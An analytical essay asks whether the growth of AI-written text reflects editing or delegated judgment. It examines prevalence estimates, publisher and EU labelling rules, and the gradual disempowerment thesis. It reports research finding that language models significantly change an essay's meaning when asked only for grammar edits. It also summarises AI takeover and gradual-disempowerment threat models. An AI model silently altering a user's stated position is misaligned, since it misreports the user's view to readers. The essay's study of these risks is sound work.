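# Does the spread of AI-written text show delegated judgment or only editing?

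## The two readings and what each claims

Language models are programs, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that write text on request. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people have used them to write scientific papers, press releases, job advertisements and complaints to their banks, and researchers find the models' characteristic words and phrasing in a growing share of published text. People disagree about what this growth means. On the *editing reading*, people mostly use language models to correct, smooth or translate what they had already decided to say. On the *delegation reading*, people mostly let the models supply the facts, the reasons and sometimes the conclusion.

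For example, a small charity might send a foundation a four-page report on what it did with a year's grant. A foundation officer pastes the report into an AI detector, a program that estimates whether a language model wrote a text, and the detector flags nearly all of it.

The officer has learnt less than it seems, because the charity's director could have used a model in several ways. She may have written the report in Portuguese and asked for an English version, written it in rough English and asked for something smoother, or typed a page of notes and had the model expand them to four pages. Or she may have uploaded the year's spreadsheets, asked what to say about the target the charity missed, and sent off whatever came back. In that case, the foundation is reading an explanation that nobody at the charity worked out. The report may also have been written without a model. Liang (2026),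 in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, tested seven widely used detectors from the early days of ChatGPT and found that they wrongly flagged more than half of a set of English-test essays by non-native writers.

Researchers usually study thousands of texts at once, but the ambiguity remains. Their usual subject is *LLM-modified text*, meaning text that a large language model (LLM) wrote or changed substantially, beyond spelling and grammar. A *prevalence estimate* is the estimated share of a body of text that is LLM-modified. Some researchers count sentences, and others count whole documents. Liang counts sentences, and tested how the method responds to research abstracts that a model had proofread, restructured or written in full. Proofreading raised the estimate by only about 1% over the method's ordinary error. Restructuring brought it to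 around 50%, and full generation to as much as 97%.

An estimate of this kind rightly leaves out most spelling help, but it rises both when a model rearranges a human's abstract and when a model makes one up. Counting documents doesn't separate these cases either. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online*, the marketing agency Graphite calls an article "primarily AI-generated" when detection tools classify most of its text as AI-written or AI-assisted. That label could cover both the report that a director translated and the one in which a director let a model explain the missed target.

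### Five levels of help

A better description of what happened to a text starts with the kind of help the person got. Five levels cover most cases: correctness, wording, content, argument and decision.

Suppose the manager of a small public library has to send her board a memo about opening hours. Her own draft reads, "Sunday visits has fell by a third since the 14 bus stopped. I want to close Sundays and open late Thursdays." The table shows what happens to that memo at each of the five levels.

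| Level | What the manager brings | What the model supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The full draft | "Has fell" becomes "have fallen"; the rest stays as it was |
| Wording | The full draft | "Since the number 14 bus stopped running, Sunday visits have fallen by a third. I propose that we close on Sundays and open late on Thursdays." |
| Content | The full draft, and a request for anything else worth mentioning | A new point: late opening would suit commuters, who cannot come during the day |
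| Argument | The wish to close on Sundays, the visitor figures, and no stated reason | The reason: with the bus gone the visitors are unlikely to return, so the staff hours would do more good on another day |
| Decision | The visitor figures, and the question of what to do about Sundays | The proposal to close |

The level of help does not depend on how many words the model wrote. In the case at the bottom of the table, the manager could read the model's answer and then write the memo in her own words. A detector would find no AI-written text, even though the proposal came from the model. In practice the levels tend to occur together, since someone who asks a model what to do will often use its wording too. The prevalence of AI-written text is therefore a loose clue to delegation, and it can overstate or understate it.

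The levels also overlap. Replacing "I want" with "I propose" changes the wording, but a board might think the manager is less sure of herself. A new fact about commuters adds content, but when placed next to the proposal it also serves as a reason for it.

### Where editing ends

The editing reading covers help with correctness and wording. Once a model adds a claim the person had not made, the help falls under the delegation reading. A single added fact is a mild case, and nobody would say the library manager had surrendered her judgment over a remark about commuters. The serious cases are those in which the model supplies the argument or makes the decision.

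Academic publishers have had to draw this line in practice. STM (2025), the publishers' trade association, advises its members to consider each type of AI assistance separately when they decide what authors may do. The journal publisher Springer Nature, in its *AI guidance for our researchers and communities*, defines "AI assisted copy editing" as improvement of a text that a human produced. The definition covers changes to wording, style and tone but excludes generative editorial work and autonomous content creation, which is close to the library memo's boundary between wording and content.

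But the risk grades in the publisher's *Springer Nature Journal Policies* (2026) separate editing from judgement less neatly. The amber grade covers uses that may influence interpretation, framing or evaluative judgement while a human stays in control. These include both suggestions about how to analyse data and "extensive copy editing". Apparently Springer Nature thinks that enough rewording can start to affect what a paper argues, and this seems right, because a model that restructures a discussion section has to choose which result comes first.

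Translation counts as help with wording, even though it replaces every word, because the claims still come from the writer. The director who wrote in Portuguese had already settled what happened, why the charity missed its target and what it would do next year, and a faithful English version contains those claims and no others. Someone who reads both languages could match each statement in one text to a statement in the other. No such check is possible for the director who uploaded spreadsheets, because she had no earlier statement to compare with. The number of surviving words is therefore a poor guide to where the claims came from.

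It isn't obvious what counts as editing, and European regulators changed their position on it this year. Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, requires companies to build a machine-readable mark into the text their systems generate, with an exception for "standard editing". In its May draft of the guidelines on that article, the European Commission (2026) classed AI translations with AI summaries as semantic changes that need a mark. By July the European Commission (2026) had moved translation to the exempt list, alongside grammar correction and minor polishing, but still required a mark for summaries. The final grouping makes more sense, because summarizing involves deciding what to drop.

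The legal boundary, however, differs slightly from the one between the two readings. The European Commission treats editing as more than standard when material changes affect a text's meaning, style or intent. A thorough rewrite in a new style might therefore need a mark even if it kept every claim. The law is meant to let readers find out how a text was produced, which they may care about for reasons unrelated to who did the thinking.

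A director who reads no English cannot check an English translation of her text, so she has to trust that the model kept her hedges and emphasis. If the model changed them, the result is no longer editing, regardless of what she asked for.

### Whose position the text states

"Footing", a 1979 essay by the sociologist Erving Goffman, reprinted in *Forms of Talk* (1981), provides a vocabulary for cases like these. Goffman divided the everyday idea of a speaker into three roles. The *animator* produces the sounds. The *author* chooses the sentiments and the words that express them. The *principal* is the person whose position the words establish, "someone who is committed to what the words say".

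In conversation one person normally fills all of these roles, so nobody needs the distinction. One of Goffman's examples of the roles being split between people is simultaneous translation, in which the interpreter voices the words without committing herself to them. The person on the podium is committed to the speech, but quite often someone else wrote it. In an example from Goodwin's *Interactive Footing* (2007), a woman called Ann tells a story and repeats something her husband Don said. Ann is the animator of the remark, while Don is its author and also its principal, which for Goodwin means that he is the one socially responsible for having said it.

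In *Reframing Footing*, Sidnell calls the range of things Goffman meant by "footing" "almost bewildering" but takes the division of the speaker to be the core of the idea. Only that division matters here, and it needs an adjustment. Goffman's author chooses both the sentiments and the words. When a model smooths the library memo, it chooses only the words, and the sentiments are still the manager's, so the role of author splits between them. The role of principal needs no adjustment, and the dispute between the two readings is about whether the person using the model is still the principal.

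Formally, the person who puts their name to a text is always its principal, because they answer for it. The manager signs the memo, and the board will blame her if it turns out badly. Springer Nature bars language models from authorship in its *AI guidance for our researchers and communities*, on the grounds that they cannot take accountability, and its later *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers* leaves responsibility with the human authors. But if being the principal meant only answering for the text, the delegation reading could never be true of anyone.

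Under Goffman's definition, though, a principal doesn't only answer for the words; the words also express the principal's beliefs. A manager who forwards a proposal she never thought about will answer for it, but the board can't learn from it what she believes about the question, because she has no belief about it. She is a principal only in the sense that she signed the proposal. On the delegation reading, there are many people like her, or at least many texts like her proposal.

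### When judgment counts as delegated

*Delegated judgment* is help at the level of argument or decision that a person adopts without assessing it independently. The lack of independent assessment is the most important part of the definition. Suppose a library manager gets a proposal from the model to close on Sundays. She rechecks the visitor figures and remembers that the job-seekers' club meets on Sunday afternoons. She calls its organiser, learns that Thursday evening would suit the club just as well, and adopts the proposal. The judgment is hers, even though the idea came from a model, as it might have come from a colleague. She would have delegated the judgment if she had simply copied the proposal into the memo and sent it.

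The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a page of questions and answers, contains a usable standard for how much assessment is enough, although the Commission wrote it for a different purpose. Anyone who professionally publishes AI-generated text on a matter of public interest must label it, unless the text went through human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Review means "deliberate examination of the substance" by a person with relevant knowledge and professional judgement, and a spelling check does not count. By that standard, the manager who rang the club had reviewed the proposal, but a manager who only fixed its commas would not have.

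People can assess a recommendation more or less thoroughly, so the definition leaves many cases unclear. A manager who sees the recommendation before looking at the figures may weigh it less freely than she thinks. The term "delegated judgment" describes who did the thinking, whether or not the arrangement was sensible. Delegating can be sensible, since people accept advice from accountants and solicitors every day without being able to check it, and would do worse if they insisted on checking.

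This also makes delegated judgment hard to measure. The manager who rang the club and the manager who pressed send may produce identical memos, so the text alone cannot show which of them delegated her judgment. Showing that requires evidence about the process, such as what the manager asked the AI for, how long she spent on the answer, or whether she can defend the proposal when a board member objects.

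Asking whether a text would have stated the same position without the model can detect the model's influence, but it can't establish that the writer delegated judgment. If the model only edited the text, the position would have been the same, perhaps in worse prose. A different position doesn't prove delegation, because people have always been open to influence from what they read, and the manager who weighed the proposal carefully would also have written something else had she never seen it.

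Both readings are about what *mostly* happens, and each can be true of different texts. A hospital might use a model to translate leaflets that its doctors wrote and also to draft a policy that no doctor reads closely. Both uses can also occur in one document, as when a charity's director writes the account of the year herself and leaves the section on future plans to the model. The balance between editing and delegation could also shift while the share of AI-written text stayed the same, if people who first used models to improve their sentences began asking them for better ideas.

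### A change nobody asked for

In a third possible case, which fits neither reading, a person asks only for editing and the model changes the position. The library manager asks for a grammar check and gets back, "Sunday visits have fallen by a third, and the board may wish to review weekend provision." The sentence is grammatical, but it leaves out her proposal to close on Sundays and any mention of Thursday evenings.

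*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports that models do this in practice, significantly altering the meaning of essays even when told to make only grammar edits. Such an *unrequested change of position* is not delegated judgment, because the manager had a view and tried to state it, and did not ask the model to choose one for her. If she notices the new sentence and decides that caution is wiser, the view is hers again. If she skims the result and sends it, the board receives a position that no person chose, much as it would under delegation, even though she would sincerely say she had used the model only for grammar.

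If the editing reading is right, the spread of AI-written text mostly means that more people can put their own views into competent prose, with people working in a second language perhaps gaining the most. If the delegation reading is right, a growing number of the memos, reviews and reports that institutions use to make decisions contain positions that nobody in those institutions has thought through. That would be an early sign of *gradual disempowerment*, a hypothesized process in which people lose influence over institutions step by step as AI replaces human participation in them.

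## Why the difference matters for gradual disempowerment

Accounts of AI catastrophe usually include a decisive event, in which a very capable system escapes its makers' control and seizes power. In January 2025 the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and five co-authors described how people could lose control without such an event. *Position* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025), the version for that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that AI could gradually erode human influence over the economy, culture and politics until people could no longer regain it.

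### Losing influence without a takeover

The argument starts with why institutions serve people. They do so partly because people control them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions have needed people. A company needs workers and customers. A government needs taxpayers, officials who will carry out its orders, and enough public consent to avoid ruling by force. Songs, news and customs last only if people make them and pass them on. Anyone an institution needs has some hold over it, even without a vote, because they can strike, refuse or leave.

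AI weakens that hold when it does people's work. Suppose a tax office replaces half its caseworkers with software. Taxpayers may get faster answers and the office may make fewer mistakes, but it now depends less on people who might have objected to a cruel rule, leaked it to a newspaper or quietly applied it leniently. This can happen simply because many offices separately choose whatever is cheaper or better, even if the software never disobeys anyone and nobody wants the outcome.

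Losing some influence over one institution would matter less if people kept their influence over the others. Governments can regulate companies that treat people badly, and public opinion can turn against governments that behave badly. Kulveit and colleagues think these corrections could fail together, because economic power shapes culture and politics, and cultural shifts change how people spend and vote. People might still be alive, prosperous and holding elections, but have no practical way to change their society's direction.

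### Where written text comes in

Text can provide evidence about the parts of the gradual disempowerment thesis that concern thought, culture and consent, but not about whether armies still need soldiers or factories still need workers. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the thesis but usefully summarises its predictions for each domain. In culture, a flood of AI-generated content would change how ideas evolve and may exploit human weaknesses to manipulate people. In the economy, people would lose their part in decisions as well as their jobs. The state would become an AI-run bureaucracy that works well but leaves citizens no real way to take part.

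All of these involve writing. Articles and stories are part of culture, organisations make many of their decisions through memos and reports, and governments rely partly on letters, petitions and consultation responses to learn what the public will accept.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) connect individual chatbot use to the gradual disempowerment thesis. Two of them, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on the original argument. Sharma and colleagues expect that people will have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they have to compete with AI alone. If the work of these teams regularly departs from what their human members value, but the teams win anyway because they are faster or more capable, important work would drift away from human values even while people were still employed to do it.

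In one example from Sharma and colleagues, a woman values a forest that a developer wants to clear, but she is short of time and asks an AI to draft her public comment. The draft misstates her position. She still sees the facts correctly and cares about the forest, and she could have written a faithful comment herself, but the action she took goes against her values. Sharma and colleagues call this disempowerment in this one situation, even though she has lost no ability.

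### Why editing is weak evidence

The gradual disempowerment thesis expects AI to make institutions depend less on people's thinking, which can happen when a model supplies the judgment in a text but not when it only edits. If a library manager decides to close on Sundays and a model only fixes the grammar in her memo, the board still needs her, because she worked through the visitor figures and the reasons and came up with the proposal herself. If the model made the proposal and she forwarded it unread, the board could have got the same memo from the software. The board then no longer depends on her thinking, though it may not know this yet and may go on paying her for years.

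AI-edited text would become more common whether or not the gradual disempowerment thesis is true. People want cleaner prose, and they would use a cheap tool to get it even if humans kept full control of their institutions. The rise in edited text is therefore weak evidence for or against the thesis. It does matter for the economy, since a model that edits and translates may take work from human editors and translators. That would be a small case of AI replacing labour, but it wouldn't show whether the people using the model have delegated their judgment to it.

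Widespread delegated judgment would be better evidence for gradual disempowerment than widespread editing, because it would be more surprising if the thesis were false. It would still fall well short of proof. Politicians have long used speechwriters without losing their offices, though in that case the state still relies on human thought. Delegated judgment would also support only the claim that AI is replacing human thought in institutions. The claims that institutions then stop serving people, and that nobody can reverse this, need other evidence.

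### Influence without delegation

Editing could shift influence too, if a great many people used the same editor. Suppose 10,000 people write to a government to oppose the closure of rural post offices, and each asks a different friend to tidy the letter. On a ten-point scale of how strongly a letter opposes the closure, the edits typically make a letter one point too weak or too strong. If these errors are independent and unbiased, they mostly cancel. The typical error in the average of *n* letters is the typical error in one letter divided by √*n*, which here is 1/√10,000, or 0.01 of a point.

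Suppose instead that all 10,000 use one language model, which softens every letter by 0.3 of a point. Each writer gets a more faithful letter than a friend would have produced. But the errors are all in the same direction, so the average falls by the full 0.3, about thirty times the typical error in the average when friends help. The government concludes that the public minds less than it does, even though every writer stated their own view and delegated none of their judgment.

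The numbers are invented, and the effect requires models to change meaning in a common direction. Abdulhai and colleagues found that models change meaning even when asked only for grammar edits, which meets the first part of that condition. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the general point that shared models can produce correlated errors across many uses. It adds that whether the errors stay local depends on how those uses interact and which safeguards still work.

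A shared nudge like this bears on the thesis differently from delegated judgment. The government in the example still needs the letter-writers, and they still know what they think, so a developer who found the fault could correct the model and the next batch of letters would be accurate. But the fault is hard to find. A writer who compares her draft with the polished version sees a slight change of tone that she may even like, and only somebody who compares thousands of drafts with their polished versions can see that the letters all shifted in the same direction.

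### When the advice is good

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether handing decisions to AI is a loss. Humans can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. An AI that shared our aims might decide better than we do and leave us with more effective control over our situation. In that case, refusing to hand over decisions would be a mistake. The essay also asks why people couldn't deal with the problems of gradual disempowerment as they emerged.

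The argument about good advice holds in many individual cases. If a model's proposal reflects library use better than the manager's, job-seekers who come on Sundays may be better off with it. But the argument assumes that the AI serves the people the decision affects, and in practice it will usually serve whoever deployed it. A model that faithfully helps a tax office collect more tax does nothing to keep the office answerable to taxpayers. The suggestion to wait and respond also assumes that somebody will notice the problem and still be able to act, but delegated judgment is hard to notice.

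Krook (2025) argues in *When Autonomy Breaks* that people would lose their autonomy even if AI acted in everyone's best interests. He compares this to conservatorship, the legal arrangement in which a guardian decides for an adult who cannot. In his scenario, as AI advice improves, deciding for oneself leads to worse outcomes than following it, so people stop deciding and lose the skill. Krook treats the loss of autonomy as a harm "for which no reward can adequately compensate".

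On that view every delegated decision is a loss, even sensible reliance on an accountant. Krook supports the premise with the case of the supposedly happy slave, but unlike a slave, who can't dismiss his master, the library manager can close the chat window. Sharma and colleagues have a more convincing position. They count a lost skill as disempowering only when people need it to see the world accurately, to judge by their own values or to act on them, and they don't regard deference as harmful in itself. Forgetting how to navigate by the stars is harmless for someone with GPS, but a manager who forgets how to tell a good reason from a bad one is worse off, because she needs that skill to know when to distrust the advice.

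### Taking decisions back

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that delegation alone does not establish permanent disempowerment. They describe a sequence in which people transfer important authority to AI, human agency erodes, the realistic means of restoring it disappear, and the loss becomes permanent. People who delegate may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. The loss becomes existential only when these means of revision are gone for good, and each step towards that point needs its own evidence. Even a long failure to recover would not prove that recovery had become impossible.

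This is correct, and it means that no study of text, however many AI-written memos it finds, can show that humans have permanently lost influence. The manager who let a model decide about Sundays can use her own judgment next month, and the board can overrule her tomorrow.

However, permanence is too strict a test for an early sign, because a sign that appeared only after the means of revision had gone would be useless. An early test should look at whether delegation is weakening those means. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest what to check: where safety relies on human intervention, people need enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond and a workable way to stop what is happening. Someone can approve a decision without being able to evaluate it, like the manager who never worked through the visitor figures. If the bus route reopens next year, she may not realise that the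 reason for closing on Sundays has gone, because she never worked it out herself.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes that once AI systems allocate resources at high speed, institutions come to see human deliberation as an expensive bottleneck and cut it. In this account, people then fall out of practice and can no longer contest what the systems do, which leaves them stuck. The early part is easy to believe, since organisations often cut slow and costly steps. The later part is much less certain, because people who have lost a skill can often relearn it or hire someone who still has it, and the systems' decisions could become much harder to contest without becoming impossible to contest.

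Institutions can also maintain the skill on purpose. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) recommends that they keep records of where human judgment corrected the system and where dependence has become too deep to explain in ordinary terms. Its test for students who delegate is whether they can still understand, defend, revise and take responsibility for the work they submit. The same test would suit the library manager, because if she passes it, she can still take the decision back, whoever wrote the memo.

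### Whether people would resist

Jedlička objects instead that gradual scenarios leave out politics. He thinks they include feedback that increases the risks but ignore feedback that would limit them, so society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. History suggests there would be opposition. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Unions in the creative industries have already gone on strike over AI. The European Union also regulates AI more strictly than the United States, and the Chinese state controls its deployment in ways that neither does, so a uniform worldwide loss of influence seems unlikely to him.

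The history of machine-breaking offers limited comfort because, as Jedlička acknowledges, its direct impact was often short-lived. The missing feedback is still a gap in the thesis. For text, the publishers' authorship rules and the European marking requirement already provide some of that feedback.

But those rules depend on how a text was produced, and delegated judgment can fall entirely outside them. A manager who takes a model's proposal and writes it up in her own words breaks no labelling rule. Unlike the weavers, who could see the looms, her board sees an ordinary memo with no sign of the model's role. Jedlička also draws on reactance theory, a psychological theory that people push back when they feel someone is threatening a freedom they value. The manager feels no threat, because she asked for the help and it saved her an afternoon. Resistance seems most likely where AI visibly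 takes jobs, and least likely where people hand over their own thinking in private.

The original argument partly answers Jedlička. As he notes, Kulveit and his co-authors assume that an AI-enhanced security apparatus would hold off a revolution. That assumption might account for the failure of revolts late in the process, but it does little to explain why voters and unions would fail to act earlier, when governments still needed them. Jedlička also concedes that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before sudden unrest interrupted it. If so, his criticism is mainly about how the process ends, and signs of delegation before then would be just as informative.

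### What each reading predicts

The two readings lead to different expectations about things researchers can measure, such as *edit magnitude*, which is how far a text differs from its human draft on a scale from 0 (unchanged) to 1 (nothing left). Low scores fit the editing reading, but high scores are harder to interpret because faithful translations also get them.

Usage logs can distinguish a request to fix a draft from a request for an opinion, but they seldom show what the person did with the answer. Transcripts also usually don't reveal the user's real values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly rate a conversation's potential to disempower the user. Comparing a draft with its polished version can show whether the meaning survived, but not whether the writer noticed a change and agreed with it.

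A *defence test*, in which authors recall, explain and justify their text without help, measures their thinking more directly. But people also forget things they wrote unaided, so the results mean little without a comparison group that wrote without a model.

Researchers can look for two kinds of convergence across many authors. *Style convergence* means that texts by different people become more alike in vocabulary and sentence form, and both readings predict it. *Content convergence* means that the texts become more alike in topics, claims, reasons or conclusions. The delegation reading predicts this much more strongly, though a shared news event could also cause it. The most direct evidence would come from decisions, if researchers could compare what people conclude in similar cases when they use one model, a different model, or none.

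The table includes the shared nudge because it looks like editing on some measures and like delegation on others.

| Evidence | Editing reading | Delegation reading | Shared nudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit magnitude | Mostly low, except in translations | Mostly high, or no human draft exists | Mostly low |
| Usage logs | People usually supply a draft and ask for corrections, smoothing or translation | People usually supply little and ask what to say, why, or what to do | Same as for editing |
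| Meaning after polishing | Claims, hedges and conclusions survive | New claims and reasons appear, and writers keep them without checking | Small changes that run the same way in most texts |
| Defence tests | Authors do about as well as people who wrote unaided | Authors struggle to give reasons or to answer objections | Authors defend their own view, which may differ slightly from the one in the text |
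| Content convergence | Style converges, while claims and reasons stay as varied as before | Reasons and conclusions converge along with style | Tone and emphasis converge, while topics and reasons stay varied |
| Decisions | Authors conclude what they would have concluded anyway | Conclusions follow the model's advice and change when the model changes | Authors' conclusions stay the same, but readers who add up many texts may decide differently |

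## What estimates of the share of AI text measure

Estimates of the share of AI text could help show whether writers are delegating judgment or only editing if the methods counted delegated and edited text differently. Most published estimates come from fitting a mixture of human and model word frequencies, looking for an excess of words that models use unusually often, or running an AI detector on each document. These methods count quite different things, but none of them measures whether the writer delegated judgment.

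### Fitting a mixture

Language models use some words far more often than people do. In computer science abstracts the most lopsided are "realm", "intricate", "showcasing" and "pivotal", which stayed rare for more than a decade and then surged in 2023. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, used differences of this kind to estimate how much of the scientific literature is LLM-modified. They treated a collection of texts as a blend:

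observed word frequencies = (1 − *α*) × human frequencies + *α* × model frequencies

Here *α* is the share of model text. The human frequencies come from papers that predate ChatGPT, and the model frequencies come from text the researchers generated with a model. The estimate is the *α* that best fits the observed texts.

Suppose "pivotal" occurs in 1 of every 1,000 human sentences and in 21 of every 1,000 model sentences, and a new batch of abstracts has it in 5 of every 1,000. Then 5 = (1 − *α*) × 1 + *α* × 21, which gives *α* = 4/20, or 20%. (These frequencies are invented.)

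A single word gives a noisy estimate, so Liang and colleagues used the whole vocabulary. For each sentence, they calculated the probability of its combination of present and absent words if a human had written it (*P*) and if a model had (*Q*). If a model wrote a share *α* of the collection's sentences, the probability of that combination is (1 − *α*)*P* + *α**Q*. They multiplied these probabilities across all the sentences and chose the *α* that made the product largest. This method estimates the share for the whole collection but does not identify which sentences came from a model.

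When Liang and colleagues tested the method on human and model sentences mixed in known proportions, its estimates were off by less than 3.5 percentage points. They estimated that *α* had reached 22.5% for computer science abstracts and 7.7% for mathematics abstracts by September 2024. For computer science abstracts from November 2022, almost all of which predate ChatGPT, the estimate was 2.4%, so false positives of that size cannot explain the rise in that field.

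The source of the model text matters more for the two readings. Liang and colleagues took paragraphs that humans had written, had a model condense each one into an outline, and then had the model expand the outline into a full paragraph. This kept the content roughly constant, so the human and model texts differed mainly in wording. If they had asked a model to write papers from titles alone, the results would have been full of invented findings.

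The method is therefore calibrated on text whose content came from a human. A sentence adds to *α* when its wording resembles how a model expands someone's points, and it would add about as much if the model had also supplied the points. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024), an earlier study, confirms that the same method picks up peer reviews that a model has expanded from an outline. A reviewer who writes the outline has already decided what is wrong with the paper, but her review can still count as LLM-modified.

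The same group applied the method outside science in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). They estimated that by 2024 models had written or modified about 18% of the text in American consumers' financial complaints, up to 24% in corporate press releases and about 14% in United Nations press releases. Growth seemed to level off from late 2023, but the researchers could not tell whether adoption had slowed or text from newer models had become harder to recognise.

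### Counting papers with excess vocabulary

The highest recent figure for scientific writing comes from a different method. In *Most Biomedical Publications Show Signs of LLM-Assisted Writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) tracked 379 words that became unusually common after ChatGPT's release, using about 1.2 million open-access biomedical papers. They extended each word's 2018–2022 frequency trend to 2025 and compared the result with its actual frequency that year. They did not need any model-written text for comparison.

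For example, if the old trend had continued, 33 of every 100 abstracts in December 2025 would have contained the word "these", but 50 did. The extra 17 must come from the 67 abstracts that would otherwise have lacked the word. If models put "these" into every abstract they wrote or edited, they would have had to write or edit 17/67 of all abstracts, or about 25%, to produce the excess. Models don't always use the word, so the true share is higher.

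Holzwarth and colleagues also counted papers that contained at least one word from a larger set. Nearly every paper written or edited with a model should contain one of these words, which brings the lower limit close to the true share. They estimate that 77% of the papers from 2025, and 89% of those from December, show signs of model use.

These estimates are percentages of papers, and a paper counts if a model was used on any part of it, so one reworded paragraph can be enough. They also depend on how human vocabulary would have changed without ChatGPT. The figure rises if scientists who don't use a model pick up "delve" from other people's AI-assisted papers, and falls if scientists avoid the word because it looks suspicious.

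Estimates differ greatly depending on whether they measure the share of sentences or the share of papers. In *AI-Assisted Writing is Growing Fastest among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) applied the mixture method to two million papers from the same archive, PubMed Central. They found that by 2024, 17% to 19% of the sentences in introductions and discussions were, in their terms, AI-generated. For the same year, Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of model use in 52% of papers. Both figures could be right, since a paper can contain some model text without being written entirely by a model.

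The mixture method can also give very different estimates for the same kind of text. Holzwarth and colleagues point out that two teams who used it on computer science abstracts from early 2024 got 35% and 18%, apparently because they had prompted their models differently. I would not rely on the exact value of any *α*, and the argument below does not depend on it.

### Classifying whole documents

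A detector classifies each document, and researchers report the share that it flags. In the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a detector on English-language web pages from the Common Crawl archive. In a random sample of 10,000 pages collected in July 2026, 10% showed significant signs of AI authorship. Many pages in such a sample are too old for a model to have written them. Among pages with publication dates after ChatGPT's release, the Pew Research Center puts the share at 35%.

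The headline figures combine pages that AI wrote with pages that it substantially edited, although the detector, developed by the company Pangram, scores each page on a scale from fully human-written to fully AI-generated.

Pew's breakdown by web address looks more relevant to gradual disempowerment. In the 2026 samples, Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI authorship on nearly one in ten .com pages but on only about 1% of .gov pages, which belong to American government bodies. The low .gov rate is mildly reassuring, but the samples mix old pages with new ones, so it may partly reflect how long government sites keep their pages. Officials also do most of their reasoning in memos and emails that never appear on a public website.

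### Three ways to get 20%

Suppose charities send a foundation 1,000 reports of 50 sentences each, and the mixture method gives *α* = 20%. That estimate amounts to 10,000 sentences of model text out of 50,000. At least three different situations would produce it.

In one case, 200 of 1,000 directors gave a model a one-line request such as "write a report on our year" and sent off the result without checking it, while the other 800 wrote their reports unaided. In a second case, all 1,000 wrote their own reports and had a model reword ten sentences in each. In a third, 200 wrote full drafts in their own languages and had a model translate them faithfully, while the other 800 wrote in English without help.

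The table shows what each method would report if it worked perfectly and counted as model text every sentence that a model generated, reworded or translated.

| What happened | Share of sentences | Reports with any model text | Reports mostly in a model's words | Reports with delegated judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 reports generated from one-line prompts | 20% | 20% | 20% | 200 |
| Ten sentences reworded in every report | 20% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
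| 200 reports translated from the directors' own drafts | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0 |

The share of sentences written by a model is the same in every case. Counting the reports that contain any model text distinguishes the rewording, because the model's sentences appear a few at a time in many reports. But nothing the methods measure distinguishes the generated reports from the translated ones, and that difference matters most for the claim that people are delegating judgment.

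In Liang's tests, restructured abstracts counted only about half as much as fully generated ones. If the same is true of reworded sentences, the directors would need to have about twenty sentences reworded in each report, instead of ten, to reach *α* = 20%. Liang did not test translation, but if translated sentences also count half as much, it would take 400 translated reports to produce the same figure. These corrections raise the amount of editing behind a given *α*, but neither case includes any delegated reports.

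Liang concludes that the estimates are a lower bound on model use because they only partly capture lighter kinds of help. They are neither a lower nor an upper bound on delegation. The translated reports rule out a lower bound, and an upper bound fails because a director who puts a model's explanation into her own words adds almost nothing to *α*. Liu and colleagues acknowledge both limitations in their own estimates, which do not show how a model was involved in a paper and may miss help with ideas or organisation that leaves little trace in the wording.

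Comparing estimates for whole papers and short passages can still rule out the idea that models now write nine papers in ten. Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of model use in 89% of whole papers in December 2025, but in only 40% of random 255-word passages. Part of the gap arises because a short passage has less room for the words that models overuse. But the figures fit a literature in which most papers contain some model text and few consist of it entirely, which is closer to the second row of the table than to the first.

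A low share of AI text in a paper is only weak evidence that the model was used just for editing, because a scientist can write nine-tenths of the paper herself and let a model write the paragraph that says what the results mean.

### Adoption by language

Who uses models might be better evidence of the kind of help they provide than the total share of AI text. People who write in a second language have more to gain from help with wording, so if writers use models only for editing, this group should adopt them faster. If writers delegate judgment, there is less reason to expect this, since a biologist in Seoul does not obviously need more help than one in Leeds in deciding what her experiment shows.

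Liu and colleagues found that the estimated share of AI-generated sentences grew faster in papers from non-English-speaking countries. Between 2021 and 2024 it rose from 3.8% to 19.3% in those papers, and from 5.7% to 17.1% in papers from English-speaking countries. Growth was also greater where adults' English was weaker. The average share rose by 3.5 percentage points in the Netherlands, which ranks first for English proficiency, and by 10.2 points in China, which ranks 91st.

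Holzwarth and colleagues report a much wider gap for 2025. They found signs of model use in 37% of papers from countries where most people speak English natively and in 72% of papers from other countries. The share was 85% for South Korea and 28% for the United Kingdom. The 37% figure is less reliable than the 72% figure because 92% of papers from native-English countries already contained at least one of the chosen marker words in 2022, which leaves little room to measure an increase.

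The gap could be an artefact of how people in different countries write. Wu and Yao (2026), in *AI evaluation may bias perceptions*, show that this is a serious problem for comparisons between countries. They built a single word-based benchmark for all countries and fields and applied it to papers from 2021, before ChatGPT. It classed about 9% of the text from the United States as AI-modified, but at most about 1% of the text from Russia, because American academic prose already looked more like a model's.

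However, this bias makes researchers in English-speaking countries look like heavier users than they are, so correcting it should usually widen the gap between them and researchers elsewhere. China is a partial exception, since Wu and Yao found that the common benchmark slightly overstated use there too. The studies of biomedical papers also remove much of the bias by comparing each group with its own earlier writing. Liu and colleagues' English-speaking group started from a higher level, as Wu and Yao's results would predict, but its level still rose more slowly.

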